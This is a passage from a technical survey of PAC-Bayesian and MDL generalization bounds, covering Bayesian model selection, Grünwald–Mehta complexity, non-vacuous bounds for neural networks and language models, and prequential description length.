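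Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2004), in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, point out that Vapnik had proved a similar bound in 1982 with equal weights for all classifiers, and that Blum and Langford were the first to allow a general prior. They also stress that having the test inputs beforehand is an advantage because the prior may depend on them, though not on the labels.

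Banerjee and Langford used this freedom to choose the number of clusters in a collection of texts. Their algorithms grouped all the documents without using labels, then gave each cluster the most common label among its labelled members. With three possible labels, stating the labels of c clusters takes c log₂ 3 bits. Stating which of ten random starts gave the clustering adds 3.3 bits, and stating c adds log₂(c(c − 1)) bits.

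One collection held messages from three internet discussion groups, on atheism, baseball and space, with half of the messages labelled. For the best of ten runs of a version of *k*-means designed for text, the bound on test error was 4.93%, or 5.46% after adding the 3.3 bits for picking that run. Among all numbers of clusters from 2 to 20, three gave the lowest bound, which matches the number of groups. Three clusters also gave this algorithm its lowest bound on messages from three groups about computers, though that bound was 32.2%. Ordinary *k*-means had its lowest bound with 13 clusters on the first collection and 10 on the second. Minimising the bound therefore selects the number of clusters with which a given algorithm predicts labels best, which need not be the number of topics.

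### Bayes' rule at the minimum of a bound

The PAC-MDL theorem measures error by the number of mistakes. With log loss, the connection between the two methods becomes an identity. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) used this identity in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* to link Bayesian model selection to error bounds.

Let the loss of model θ on an observation x be −ln p_θ(x), and set β = n in the Gibbs posterior. The total loss is minus the log of the probability of the whole sample, so

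e^(−n r̂(θ)) = p_θ(data).

The Gibbs posterior is then π(θ) p_θ(data)/Z, where

Z = E_π[p_θ(data)].

This is Bayes' rule, and Z, the *marginal likelihood*, is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to the data. The identity that singled out the Gibbs posterior in the section on PAC-Bayesian bounds now reads

n r̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖Bayes posterior) − ln Z.

Catoni's bound depends on the left side, which is also the average length in nats of a bits-back message. It is smallest when ρ is the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is −ln Z, the length of the Bayesian mixture's code. For the coin with 550 heads, this minimum is 993.5 + 3.9 = 997.4 bits, as calculated earlier.

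If every log loss lies between a and b nats, Catoni's bound for the Bayesian posterior becomes

risk ≤ a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) · (1 − e^a (δZ)^(1/n)).

The right side falls as Z rises. If the classes have equal weights and the same a and b, the class with the highest marginal likelihood therefore has both the shortest mixture code and the lowest bound. If the user weights the classes unequally and gives class M_j the share w_j of δ, choosing the class with the lowest bound means minimising −ln w_j − ln Z_j, which is also the MDL rule.

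Others had seen parts of this before. According to Germain and colleagues, Matthias Seeger remarked on the similar trade-off in his thesis, and Grünwald stated the identity in 2012, building on work by Tong Zhang. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) adds that McAllester's 1998 paper contained bounds, in a different setting, that depend explicitly on the marginal likelihood.

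Germain and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with 15 noisy points from a sine curve and polynomials of degree one to seven. The marginal likelihood was highest for degree three. The divergence from the prior rose with every degree, while the empirical risk fell sharply from degree two to three and only slightly after that. On 1,000 fresh points, the risk tended to rise beyond degree four.

They also compared selecting one class with averaging over all of them. Averaging gives a tighter bound because it uses the sum of the Z_j rather than only the largest. For the same reason, the code for a mixture of classes is shorter than the code for the best class plus its name.

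### A good ranking from a useless limit

The bound can rank classes as MDL does and still be too loose to be a useful guarantee. Let M_1 contain the coins with a chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, with a uniform prior, and let M_0 contain only the fair coin. After 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, with δ = 0.05, the bound on the log loss is 1.739 bits per toss for M_1 and 1.743 for M_0, so the bound and MDL both favour M_1. But predicting with the fair coin always loses exactly one bit per toss, so a guarantee of at most 1.7 bits adds nothing.

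If the share of heads stayed at 55%, more data would hardly lower the bound for M_1, which would settle at about 1.73 bits. This is because setting β = n in the simplest PAC-Bayesian bound, for a loss between 0 and 1, makes the term β/8n equal 1/8 for every sample size. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the link to Bayesian inference as interesting despite this "lack of convergence". Setting β = √n instead gives M_1 a bound of 1.22 bits after 1,000 tosses, and this bound approaches the true risk as n grows. However, the posterior that minimises it is no longer the Bayesian one, and the corresponding penalty weight λ is √n, not 1.

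Grünwald and Langford showed that, for classifiers, a penalty weight of 1 can leave the selected model worse than the best one however much data is available. So even a better proof could not close the gap for every source under that rule.

The ranking also depends on using the same range of losses for both classes. Every loss under the fair coin, M_0, is exactly one bit, so a bound computed from that class's range alone would be one bit. A user who computed it that way would choose M_0, even though the marginal likelihood favours the other class.

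### Losses without an upper limit

Many log losses have no upper limit. Under a normal distribution, an observation far enough from the mean can have any loss at all. Germain and colleagues replaced the fixed range with a condition on how often extreme values occur. Draw a model from the prior and an observation from the source, and let V be the model's risk minus its loss on that observation. The loss is *sub-gamma*, with variance factor τ² and scale c, if

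ln E[e^(tV)] ≤ t²τ²/(2(1 − ct)) for all t between 0 and 1/c.

The condition limits how often a model does much better on one observation than it does on average. If c is below one, then with probability at least 1 − δ the Bayesian posterior satisfies

risk ≤ −(1/n) ln(δZ) + τ²/(2(1 − c)).

The first term is the mixture's code length per observation, plus ln(1/δ)/n. The second is added because the losses are unbounded, and it does not shrink as n grows.

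In a simulated regression with 20 input variables, τ² was about 0.28 and c about 0.005, so the permanent gap was 0.14 nats. At every sample size up to a million, the bound was still tighter than two bounds for bounded losses, which Germain and colleagues computed by cutting off extreme values. One of these, with β = √n, converges to the true risk but gave good guarantees only above about 100,000 observations.

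For linear regression, τ² depends on the true coefficients and the true noise, which a user does not know. It also grows with the number of input variables. Adding 20 variables with no effect on the outcome would raise the gap in the simulation from 0.14 to 0.19 nats per observation. That increase comes to more than 70 bits over 1,000 observations and more than 70,000 bits over a million. The theorem on class selection avoids this problem by assuming that all the classes share the same τ² and c. Without that assumption, the class with the highest marginal likelihood need not have the lowest bound.

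### Turning any loss into a probability

Germain's identity needs log loss, because only then is e^(−loss) a probability. For other losses, one has to build the probabilities first.

Zhang, whose *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* improved on Barron and Cover's rates, proposed a general penalty in 2006. Let h* be the model with the lowest risk, and let R_h be the loss of h minus the loss of h*, on one observation or summed over the sample. Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, describe Zhang's *information complexity* as

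(1/n) [ E_ρ[R_h(data)] + KL(ρ‖π)/η ].

The loss of h* does not depend on ρ, so minimising this over ρ gives the Gibbs posterior with β = ηn. With log loss and η = 1, this is again the Bayesian posterior.

Grünwald and Mehta, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2019, showed that the information complexity and the NML regret are both special cases of one quantity. They begin by giving each model h a probability distribution

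q_h(x) = p(x) e^(−ηR_h(x)) / E_p[e^(−ηR_h)],

where p is the true source. Observations on which h does better than h* become more probable, and those on which it does worse become less probable. The denominator makes the total one.

Suppose h* errs on 10% of examples and h on 25%, and their errors are independent. With 0–1 error and η = ln 3, the probabilities change as follows.

| Correct on the example | True probability | Probability under q_h |
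|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Only h* | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Only h | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Neither | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Under q_h the two classifiers have swapped error rates, so q_h describes a world in which h is the better one.

With a distribution for each model, Shtarkov's sum applies to any loss:

COMP(M) = (1/η) ln Σ_x max_{h in M} q_h(x),

where the sum runs over all possible samples x of size n. If the loss is log loss, η is 1 and the source is in the class, then h* is the source and q_h is simply the distribution p_h. COMP is then the ordinary NML regret.

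### Two choices of luckiness function

The general version includes a luckiness function v, which may now depend on the data as well as on the model. For a posterior ρ, the complexity is

COMP(ρ, v) = (1/η) ( E_ρ[−ln v] + ln S ),

S = Σ_x exp( E_ρ[ln(q_h(x) v(x, h))] ).

If v is constant and ρ puts all its weight on the model with the highest q_h(x), this is the NML complexity of the class. Any other rule that picks a single model gives a value no greater than the NML complexity.

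The PAC-Bayesian penalty comes from setting v = π(h)/ρ(h). The average of −ln v under ρ is then KL(ρ‖π). To bound S, note that the exponential of an average logarithm is at most the ordinary average. Hence

S ≤ Σ_x E_ρ[q_h(x) π(h)/ρ(h)] = E_π[Σ_x q_h(x)] = 1,

because ρ cancels and each q_h adds up to one. Since ln S is not positive, the complexity is at most KL(ρ‖π)/η, which is Zhang's penalty. The KL penalty therefore has some slack in it, and the NML penalty does not depend on a prior at all.

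Both give a guarantee through the same theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[A_h] ≤ (1/n) ( E_ρ[R_h(data)] + COMP(ρ, v) ) + ln(1/δ)/(ηn),

where A_h = −(1/η) ln E_p[e^(−ηR_h)]. If one leaves out the last term, multiplies the left side minus the right by ηn and takes the exponential, the average over samples is exactly one. No slack enters at this step, whatever luckiness function the user picks.

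The choice matters for very large classes, where Grünwald and Mehta note that standard PAC-Bayesian bounds give rates that are too slow. With a constant v, they could instead bound COMP by the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs. This let them recover the best known rates for choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk.

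For class selection, they use two-part codes. The message first names a class, with weight w_j, and then uses that class's NML code. The luckiness function that corresponds to this message is w_j e^(−η COMP(M_j)) for every model in M_j. (For classes that overlap, the user counts each model in the class that the message names.) S is again at most one, this time because the class weights add up to at most one. Selection then means minimising

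n r̂(ĥ_j) + (1/η) ln(1/w_j) + COMP(M_j),

where ĥ_j is the model in M_j with the lowest empirical risk. With log loss and η = 1, and with a true model in every class, this is MDL's rule. If the user keeps a posterior in each class instead of a single model, the last term becomes KL(ρ‖π_j)/η and the first becomes n r̂(ρ).

### What the common formula leaves open

The theorem bounds A_h, but the user wants to bound the excess risk, E_p[R_h]. In the example with error rates of 10% and 25%, the excess risk is 0.15, while A_h is 0.136 for η = 0.1, 0.081 for η = 0.5 and only 0.013 for η = 1. A_h reaches zero at η = ln 3, or about 1.1, and is negative for larger η, so a bound on it then gives no information about the risk. For a likelihood with a 10% error rate, each mistake changes the log-likelihood by ln 9, which is twice ln 3, so ln 3 is the critical learning rate of ½ from the last section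 on a different scale.

The problem is harder when the competitor's error rate is close to the best classifier's. If h errs on 11% of examples, again independently of h*, the critical η is 0.106. The penalty is KL/η, so at the critical values each bit of KL must be offset by 0.63 fewer mistakes when the competitor errs on 25% of examples, and by 6.5 fewer when it errs on 11%. In the second case the two classifiers still disagree on 19% of examples, so chance can easily hide the difference of one percentage point between their error rates.

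The *Bernstein condition* describes how disagreement and excess risk are related. It holds with exponent κ, between 0 and 1, if for some constant B every model satisfies

E[R_h²] ≤ B (E[R_h])^κ.

For 0–1 error, the left side is the probability that exactly one of h and h* is right. If h* never errs, this equals the excess risk, so the condition holds with κ = 1. With κ = 0 it always holds for bounded losses, since it then asks for nothing more. For a posterior that fits the sample at least as well as h* does, Grünwald and Mehta obtain an excess risk of order

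(KL(ρ‖π)/n)^(1/(2−κ)).

The rate is 1/n in the easiest case and 1/√n in the hardest. To reach this rate with a Gibbs posterior, the user must adapt η to κ, which is unknown. SafeBayes is one way to estimate η from the data.

The common formula therefore settles the form of the penalty, but not its weight or what the user can compute.

| Method | Loss | η | What the sample gives |
|---|---|---|---|
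| MDL with a mixture | Log loss | 1 | The exact code length, without a limit on risk |
| PAC-Bayesian bound | Between 0 and 1 | β/n, of order 1/√n with noisy labels | A limit on risk |
| Germain and colleagues | Log loss | 1 | −ln Z, but not τ² or c |
| Grünwald and Mehta | Any bounded loss | Adapted to the source | The KL penalty for a chosen η, but not q_h or the exact COMP |

The last row reflects a drawback of the theorem's generality. For most losses, nobody can write down the code whose length the theorem uses, because the distributions q_h depend on the true source and the best model, which are both unknown. A user can still replace the exact complexity with an upper bound such as KL(ρ‖π)/η. Choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk within a single class requires no value of η, but choosing among classes does, because η determines how many fewer mistakes a larger class must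 make to offset its longer name.

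## PAC-Bayesian guarantees for neural networks, 2002 to 2026

The general theorem of the last section contains quantities that nobody can compute. Researchers who want a numerical bound for a neural network have mostly kept to the older bounds, which need only a sample and a prior, and tried to make the penalty small. This is hard because a network often has many more weights than training examples.

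### Why counting weights fails

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, reports results for the simplest approach on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The prior on every weight is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The posterior adds as much noise to the trained weights as possible without lowering accuracy by more than three percentage points. For a network with 101,770 weights, this noise had a standard deviation of 0.048. Narrowing the standard deviation of one weight from 1 to 0.048 adds about 2.5 nats (3.7 bits) to the complexity penalty, so the penalty for the whole network is about 258,000 nats. The square-root form of the bound then gives an upper limit of 148% on the error. For a network with 4.2 million weights, the limit is 947%.

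The kl form never exceeds 100%, but it does not rescue this approach. For a network that makes no mistakes on the sample, it is approximately

risk ≤ 1 − 2^(−KL/n),

with KL in bits. Random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, so the bound is non-vacuous only if KL is below log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per image. That is also the number of bits it takes to write down one label. A network that fits its data perfectly therefore gets a non-vacuous bound only if its penalty is shorter than a plain list of the labels, and MDL would apply the same test. The network above costs 6.2 bits per image.

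The number of weights matters here only because the prior and the noise are the same for every weight. In Hinton and van Camp's scheme, a weight whose exact value matters little adds almost nothing to the description length. With a similar prior and noise, the penalty can depend much more on what the network has learned than on its size.

### The recipe

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2002), John Langford and Rich Caruana measured how much noise each weight of a small trained network could tolerate, and used those noise levels to define the posterior. Their bounds were two to three orders of magnitude tighter than the best ones for networks without noise.

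Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied the method to larger networks in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network with 471,000 weights on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9.

1. Fix a prior. They centred a normal prior on the random weights from which training starts, since these do not depend on the data. They picked its width from a list fixed in advance and paid for the choice with a union bound.
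2. Find a noisy network near the trained one. They gave each weight its own noise level, then adjusted the weights and the noise together to make the bound as small as possible.
3. Compute the penalty. The divergence was 5,144 nats, which is about 0.016 bits per weight.
4. Invert the bound. The noisy network erred on 2.8% of the training images. The penalty is 5,144/55,000 = 0.094 nats per image, and the largest r for which kl(0.028, r) stays within that is about 0.16.

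The published upper limit on the noisy network's error is 16.1%, and its error on test images was 3.4%. The guarantee covers a network that draws fresh noise for every prediction. The trained network without noise had a lower test error, 1.8%, but the theorem does not apply to it. When Dziugaite and Roy gave the images random labels, the network could still learn most of the labels, but the penalty rose about fortyfold and the limit exceeded 100%. The penalty thus reflected how much the network had memorised, although the architecture was the same.

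The alternative to adding noise is to compress the network. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2018) gave each network a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its compressed file in bits. This is the countable bound, with the file format defining the prior. They tested it on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand categories, using a small network that they compressed by removing many of its weights and rounding the rest. After a deduction for the noise the remaining weights could tolerate, the description took about 2.9 million bits. The resulting upper bound on the error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing and an actual error of about 40%. The bound was non-vacuous but of little use for deciding whether to rely on the network.

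Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) got much shorter files in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They restricted training to a random subspace with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights, so the file had to store only a few coarsely rounded coordinates. Sender and receiver can both generate the subspace from a shared random seed. The upper bound on the error rate was 11.6% on MNIST with all ten digits and 58.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both bounds apply to the compressed network, which always makes the same prediction for a given input.

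### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and is usually scored by log loss. The standard theorems do not cover this task because log loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on one another.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues counted whole documents as the independent observations. They capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so that no token has a probability near zero. Their upper bound on the expected loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform random guessing. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so this method has to compress the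 models more than a hundredfold, which ruins their predictions.

In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, which raised the sample size enormously and gave non-vacuous limits for models with up to 70 billion weights. Finzi and colleagues then tightened the result with an inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies. Write V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C for the model's code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving out a negligible term for δ, the limit is

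risk ≤ r̂ + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + q.

Here r̂ is the original model's loss on the training text, Σ measures the variation in the loss, and q is the loss added by rounding the weights. The term √(2C) comes from mixing in the uniform distribution.

They illustrate the formula with a vocabulary of 50,000 and three bits per weight. They assume 20 training tokens per weight, which makes good use of a fixed computing budget. C is then about 1/9. The four added terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in all. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the limit is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, per token.

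This formula gives another answer to the question of what a bit of prior cost is worth. A small increase in C raises the limit by

ln V + (Σ + √2)/(2√C)

times as much, which is about 13 in the example. Each extra bit in the model's description must therefore shorten the encoding of the training text by about 13 bits, whereas standard MDL asks for one. Most of the 13 is ln V, the loss of a random guess. If models and training texts grow in proportion, the figure stays about the same. If only the text grows, it eventually rises as the square root of the number of tokens, as it does for classifiers with noisy labels.

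The theorem bounds the average loss on new tokens drawn from the true source, one for each position in the training text, given the tokens before it. It does not cover new documents. Nobody can redraw the next token of an existing text, so the bounded loss can only be compared with a stand-in such as loss on held-out text. The certified model also differs slightly from the one people use. Its weights are rounded, and in the example it spreads about a tenth of its probability evenly over all tokens.

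*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the code by encoding a model through its training. A student network learns from samples that it generates itself, and the code records only which of them a stronger teacher selected. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, this takes about one bit per weight. If Σ stays at 0.1 and rounding adds no loss, reducing the code from four bits per weight to one lowers the gap between the limit and the training loss from about 2.1 nats to 0.7. The limit applies to the student (again after mixing with a uniform distribution), so getting a guarantee for an existing model requires training a student to imitate it.

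Qiu and colleagues found that their bounds fell as models and training texts grew together, partly because larger models needed fewer bits per weight. If that trend continues, the gap will shrink to zero. Finzi and colleagues had made a similar prediction from an estimate of the information in a model, rather than from the length of a usable code.

### Choosing a network by its bound

Training several architectures and keeping the one with the lowest bound can go wrong, as Dziugaite and Roy's results show. Their network with one hidden layer of 600 units had a bound of 16.1% and a test error of 3.4%. With three such layers, the bound was 20.1% and the test error 3.2%. Selecting by the bound would pick the first network. The difference in test error is about 20 images out of 10,000 and could be chance, but the test results show no sign of the four-point advantage that the bound gives the smaller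 network.

A smaller upper bound on one network's risk proves that it is better only if the other network's risk is known to exceed that bound. The kl bound also gives a lower bound on the risk, because it restricts how far risk and empirical risk can differ in either direction. For the one-layer network, though, the lower bound is below 0.1%, so the true error could be anywhere from almost zero to 16.1%, and the range for the three-layer network contains nearly all of the same values. The 10,000 test images are enough to estimate the one-layer network's error to within about half a percentage point.

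The choice of code can also reverse the ranking of models. Qiu and colleagues trained models of various sizes on the same 2 billion tokens. Larger models predicted new text better, and the bounds from requential coding also fell with size. Bounds that charged four bits per weight were competitive only for small models with many tokens per weight, even assuming that rounding did no harm. For a model with a billion weights, four bits per weight put C, the code length per training token, at 1.39 nats, which makes the bound worse than random guessing. A user who trusted the four-bit bounds would choose too small a model, because the code wastes bits on larger models that generalise no worse.

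The comparison is more informative when one code describes all the candidates efficiently. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was lowest after about one pass, because the penalty then rose faster than the training loss fell. This agrees with the general experience that a model starts to memorise text it sees repeatedly. Even so, that point is the best trade-off under this bound, which penalises each bit about 13 times as heavily as MDL does, and the test loss may reach its minimum later.

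Simeone and Romano (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that bounds on average error provide no usable measure of uncertainty for individual inputs. For example, knowing that a network misreads at most 16% of digits does not help a user tell which digits it misreads.

### Is the prior doing all the work?

These bounds are valid for any prior fixed in advance, even if they are small only because someone found a prior that happens to favour the network that training produces. But a sceptic can raise that possibility against the claim in the title of Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 paper, that such bounds can *explain* generalisation. A small divergence shows that the network is simple relative to the prior, but not why that kind of simplicity should go with a good fit to photographs or text.

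The objection is strongest when part of the data is used to choose the prior. The user trains a network on one part of the sample, centres the prior on the result, and computes the bound from the rest. The bound is still valid because the prior does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. This approach also gives much lower bounds. Lotfi and colleagues reduced theirs from 11.6% to 1.4% on MNIST and from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

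Vashishtha objects that this practice leaves fewer examples for the bound, that the penalty still grows with the number of weights, and that the user has to search for good noise levels and account for the search. The first objection is minor compared with the gain, since giving up half the sample widens a margin that scales as 1/√n by a factor of only 1.4. The second depends on how far the weights move and how much the noise has to narrow after the prior is set. If the weights don't move and the noise doesn't narrow, the penalty is zero for any number of weights.

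*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) also gives a theoretical argument for fitted priors. It shows that a prior fitted on part of the data sometimes gives a better bound than the best prior that someone could choose with complete knowledge of the source but without seeing the sample, and that fitting the prior can turn a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one. Training depends on the particular sample and on random choices, so its outcome can be hard to predict even for someone who knows the source.

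But the more the prior has learned, the less the bound depends on complexity. Suppose a network trained on half of MNIST makes mistakes on 1% of the other half, and the user doesn't train it further. The posterior equals the prior, so the divergence is zero, and the kl bound with δ = 0.05 limits the risk to about 1.3%. This is a test-set bound, and it would be the same for a network a thousand times larger.

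*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows that if two adaptors (small sets of adjustments to a pretrained model) make equally many mistakes on validation data, a bound computed on those data gives them the same guarantee, even if one is a thousand bits long and the other a million. The paper presents this as a limitation of validation bounds, which it is if the aim is to understand why an adaptor works. But for someone who only has to choose between the two, equal validation errors are good evidence that they will perform about equally well, and the difference in length is no reason to prefer either.

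Adaptors also make it possible to use a strong prior without giving up any of the sample. If the pretrained model was fixed before the task's data arrived, the bound penalises only the code length of the adaptor, not the model's billions of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses very small adaptors in this way for models that learn from problems with checkable answers. That setting needs extra theory because the model generates its own training attempts, and their distribution changes as it learns. The proof fails if the task's examples were in the pretraining text, because the prior then depends on the sample.

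The same idea works for prompts, the instructions given to a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that bounds with uninformative priors can be vacuous because there are so many possible prompts, especially when examples are few. For instance, a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 1,561 bits to encode if all such prompts have equal weight. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the countable bound at δ = 0.05 limits its risk to 66%, which is worse than guessing. Sensible instructions are much more predictable than random tokens, so a prior taken from a language model's own probabilities might encode the same prompt in 300 bits, which would lower the limit to 19%.

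### A bound that ignores the network

In October 2026, Vashishtha proposed removing the number of network weights from the bound without splitting the data. The method starts with a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over possible sources of data, and updates it on the sample. A draw from the updated process consists of the observed examples with random weights, plus a small share of artificial examples. Training networks on draws from the original process gives a prior over networks, and training them on draws from the updated process gives the posterior. The guarantee applies to a network drawn at random from this posterior.

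The argument starts from the fact that passing two distributions through the same training procedure cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the two distributions over networks is therefore at most the divergence between the two distributions over data sources, whatever the size of the network.

To calculate the second divergence, Vashishtha divides the space of images into 256 cells and compares only the share of the data in each cell. This step fails because merging points into cells discards information, which makes the result smaller than the full divergence, so it cannot replace it as an upper limit. With the uniform base distribution used in the experiments, the full divergence is infinite because the updated process gives positive probability to the exact images in the sample, which have zero probability under the original process.

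If there is only one cell, all the data lie in it before and after the update, so the calculated divergence is zero. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem would then limit every network's risk to its training error plus 0.9 percentage points. That limit fails for a procedure that memorises random labels for ten digits, which has no training error but is wrong on 90% of new images.

The reported results fit this diagnosis. The six networks have between 7,850 and 4.2 million weights, and their bounds range from 8.78% to 16.08%. Each bound is the training error plus exactly 8.70 percentage points, so choosing the network with the lowest bound means choosing the one with the lowest training error, which is the rule that complexity penalties are meant to correct. All the bounds are above the networks' test errors, but any large enough number would be too. The paper also lists Dziugaite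 and Roy's approach as vacuous for networks with a million weights or more, although in 2017 they reported a bound of 22.3% for a network with 2.4 million.

### Does an explanation need universal induction?

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) takes the objection about priors much further. In its example, a learner is trying to identify a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Of all the functions that agree with these observations, exactly one in 19 gives any particular value at 0. A learner who starts with equal weights on all functions therefore predicts unseen values no better than chance. Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems.

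Requiring the function to come from a small class does not help, because a rival function can belong to a class of the same size. Modulo 19, the function x belongs to the class of straight lines, which has 361 members. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three observations equally well, predicts 9 at 0, and belongs to a class of 361 cubics that share their first two coefficients. If the functions within each class have equal weight, either function takes 8.5 bits to name, and the bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk is the same. In PAC-Bayesian terms, applying the same reversible transformation to the prior and the posterior leaves the divergence between them unchanged.

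They also argue that experience cannot settle which prior to use, because learning from past problems what the next one will be like is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. Their own answer is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs that gives shorter programs more weight. To avoid choosing a programming language arbitrarily, they let the programs use everything the learner already has access to, such as existing software and data.

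Like any of MDL's mixture codes, this one does worse than a program in the mixture by at most that program's code length. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper bound, in which a program can outperform the mixture by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the learner could not already access. Since no procedure can create such information, they conclude that no realistic method does much better than the mixture.

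They are right that a bound on the gap cannot justify a prior, but they go too far in suggesting that No Free Lunch theorems also undermine guarantees about the risk itself. Nobody can promise a low risk before seeing the data without assumptions about the source, but afterwards the training error is known and can be used to bound the risk. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% assumes that new digits come from the same source as the sample, which the counting argument does not assume. It does not require their prior to suit handwritten digits. If labels were arbitrary, the PAC-Bayesian theorem would still hold but the bound would be useless, as it was when Dziugaite and Roy randomised the labels.

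The word "requires" in the title is also too strong. Regularities in handwriting and the functions that training tends to find can explain why a network recognises digits. People learned of those regularities by induction, but the explanation does not have to justify induction from total ignorance. Requiring such a justification is more reasonable for general-purpose models, which people apply to tasks nobody had in mind during training. Even there, the theorem guarantees only that the ideal predictor does not do much worse than accessible alternatives, all of which may predict badly.

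Solomonoff induction is also an ideal that no computer can carry out, unlike the networks in this section, and the theorem applies only to log loss. For 0–1 error, Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence of bits on which the method gets every prediction wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. They consider such a sequence unnatural, but have no general bound that excludes it.

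Their evidence that real networks favour short programs is partial, as they acknowledge. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings computes functions that much narrower networks could also compute. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, a function that occupies a large share of the prior has a small penalty, so the low divergences that Dziugaite and Roy measured are some evidence for a bias of this kind. However, a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and it is not yet known whether the bias extends to short programs in general or whether practical training methods preserve it.

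## Measuring description length in neural networks, 2018 to 2026

The bounds in the last section needed a code for a network's weights, and much of their looseness came from inefficient codes. A prequential code, which predicts each label from the earlier ones, needs no code for the weights. Researchers have used such codes since 2018 to measure how much a network learns from its data, and more recently to predict how well it will do on new data.

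### Compressing the labels of two image collections

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) asked how many bits it takes to send the labels of 60,000 MNIST digits, or of 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, to a receiver who already has the images. Without compression, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

| Code | MNIST, bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits | Test accuracy |
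|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | Over 8.6 million | 98.4% | Over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | Over 400,000 | 98.4% | Over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures count only the weights, and they already exceed the plain list. The variational code is Hinton and van Camp's bits-back scheme, with independent normal noise on every weight. (Elsewhere the paper gives it 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.)

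In the prequential code for CIFAR-10, the sender encodes the first ten labels as a plain list. She trains a network on them, uses its predictions to encode the next ten, retrains on all 20, encodes the next 20, and continues in this way, doubling the training set each time. She trains the last network on 40,960 labels and uses it to encode the remaining 9,040.

The receiver doesn't need to be sent the weights, because he can compute them by running the same training program, with the same random seed, on the labels he has already decoded. Labels take many bits only where the current network predicts them badly, so even a network with a million weights can give a short message if it learns quickly.

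Classical theory gives no reason to expect such a large advantage, since two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have about the same regret for well-behaved classes. Neural networks break the assumptions behind that result, because many weight settings produce the same predictions and standard training uses techniques such as early stopping instead of finding the best fit.

The variational code is longer than the Bayesian mixture's code by the divergence of the chosen posterior from the true one. A posterior concentrated on one ordering of a layer's hidden units contributes to this excess, because the code must specify the ordering even though it doesn't affect the network's predictions. For a layer of 120 units, this takes log₂ 120! ≈ 660 bits, a small share of the 18,000-bit difference on MNIST. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may also have been imperfect, or that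 even the exact mixture may have a long code. They tried several priors with similar results, and left the question open.

Their figures omit the training program, which sender and receiver must share. Only about 500 characters of it would fit in 4,100 bits. The omission matters little when the candidates use similar programs. However, the best CIFAR-10 network came from a 2015 post, "92.45% on CIFAR-10 in Torch", so earlier work on the same photographs had helped to shape the code.

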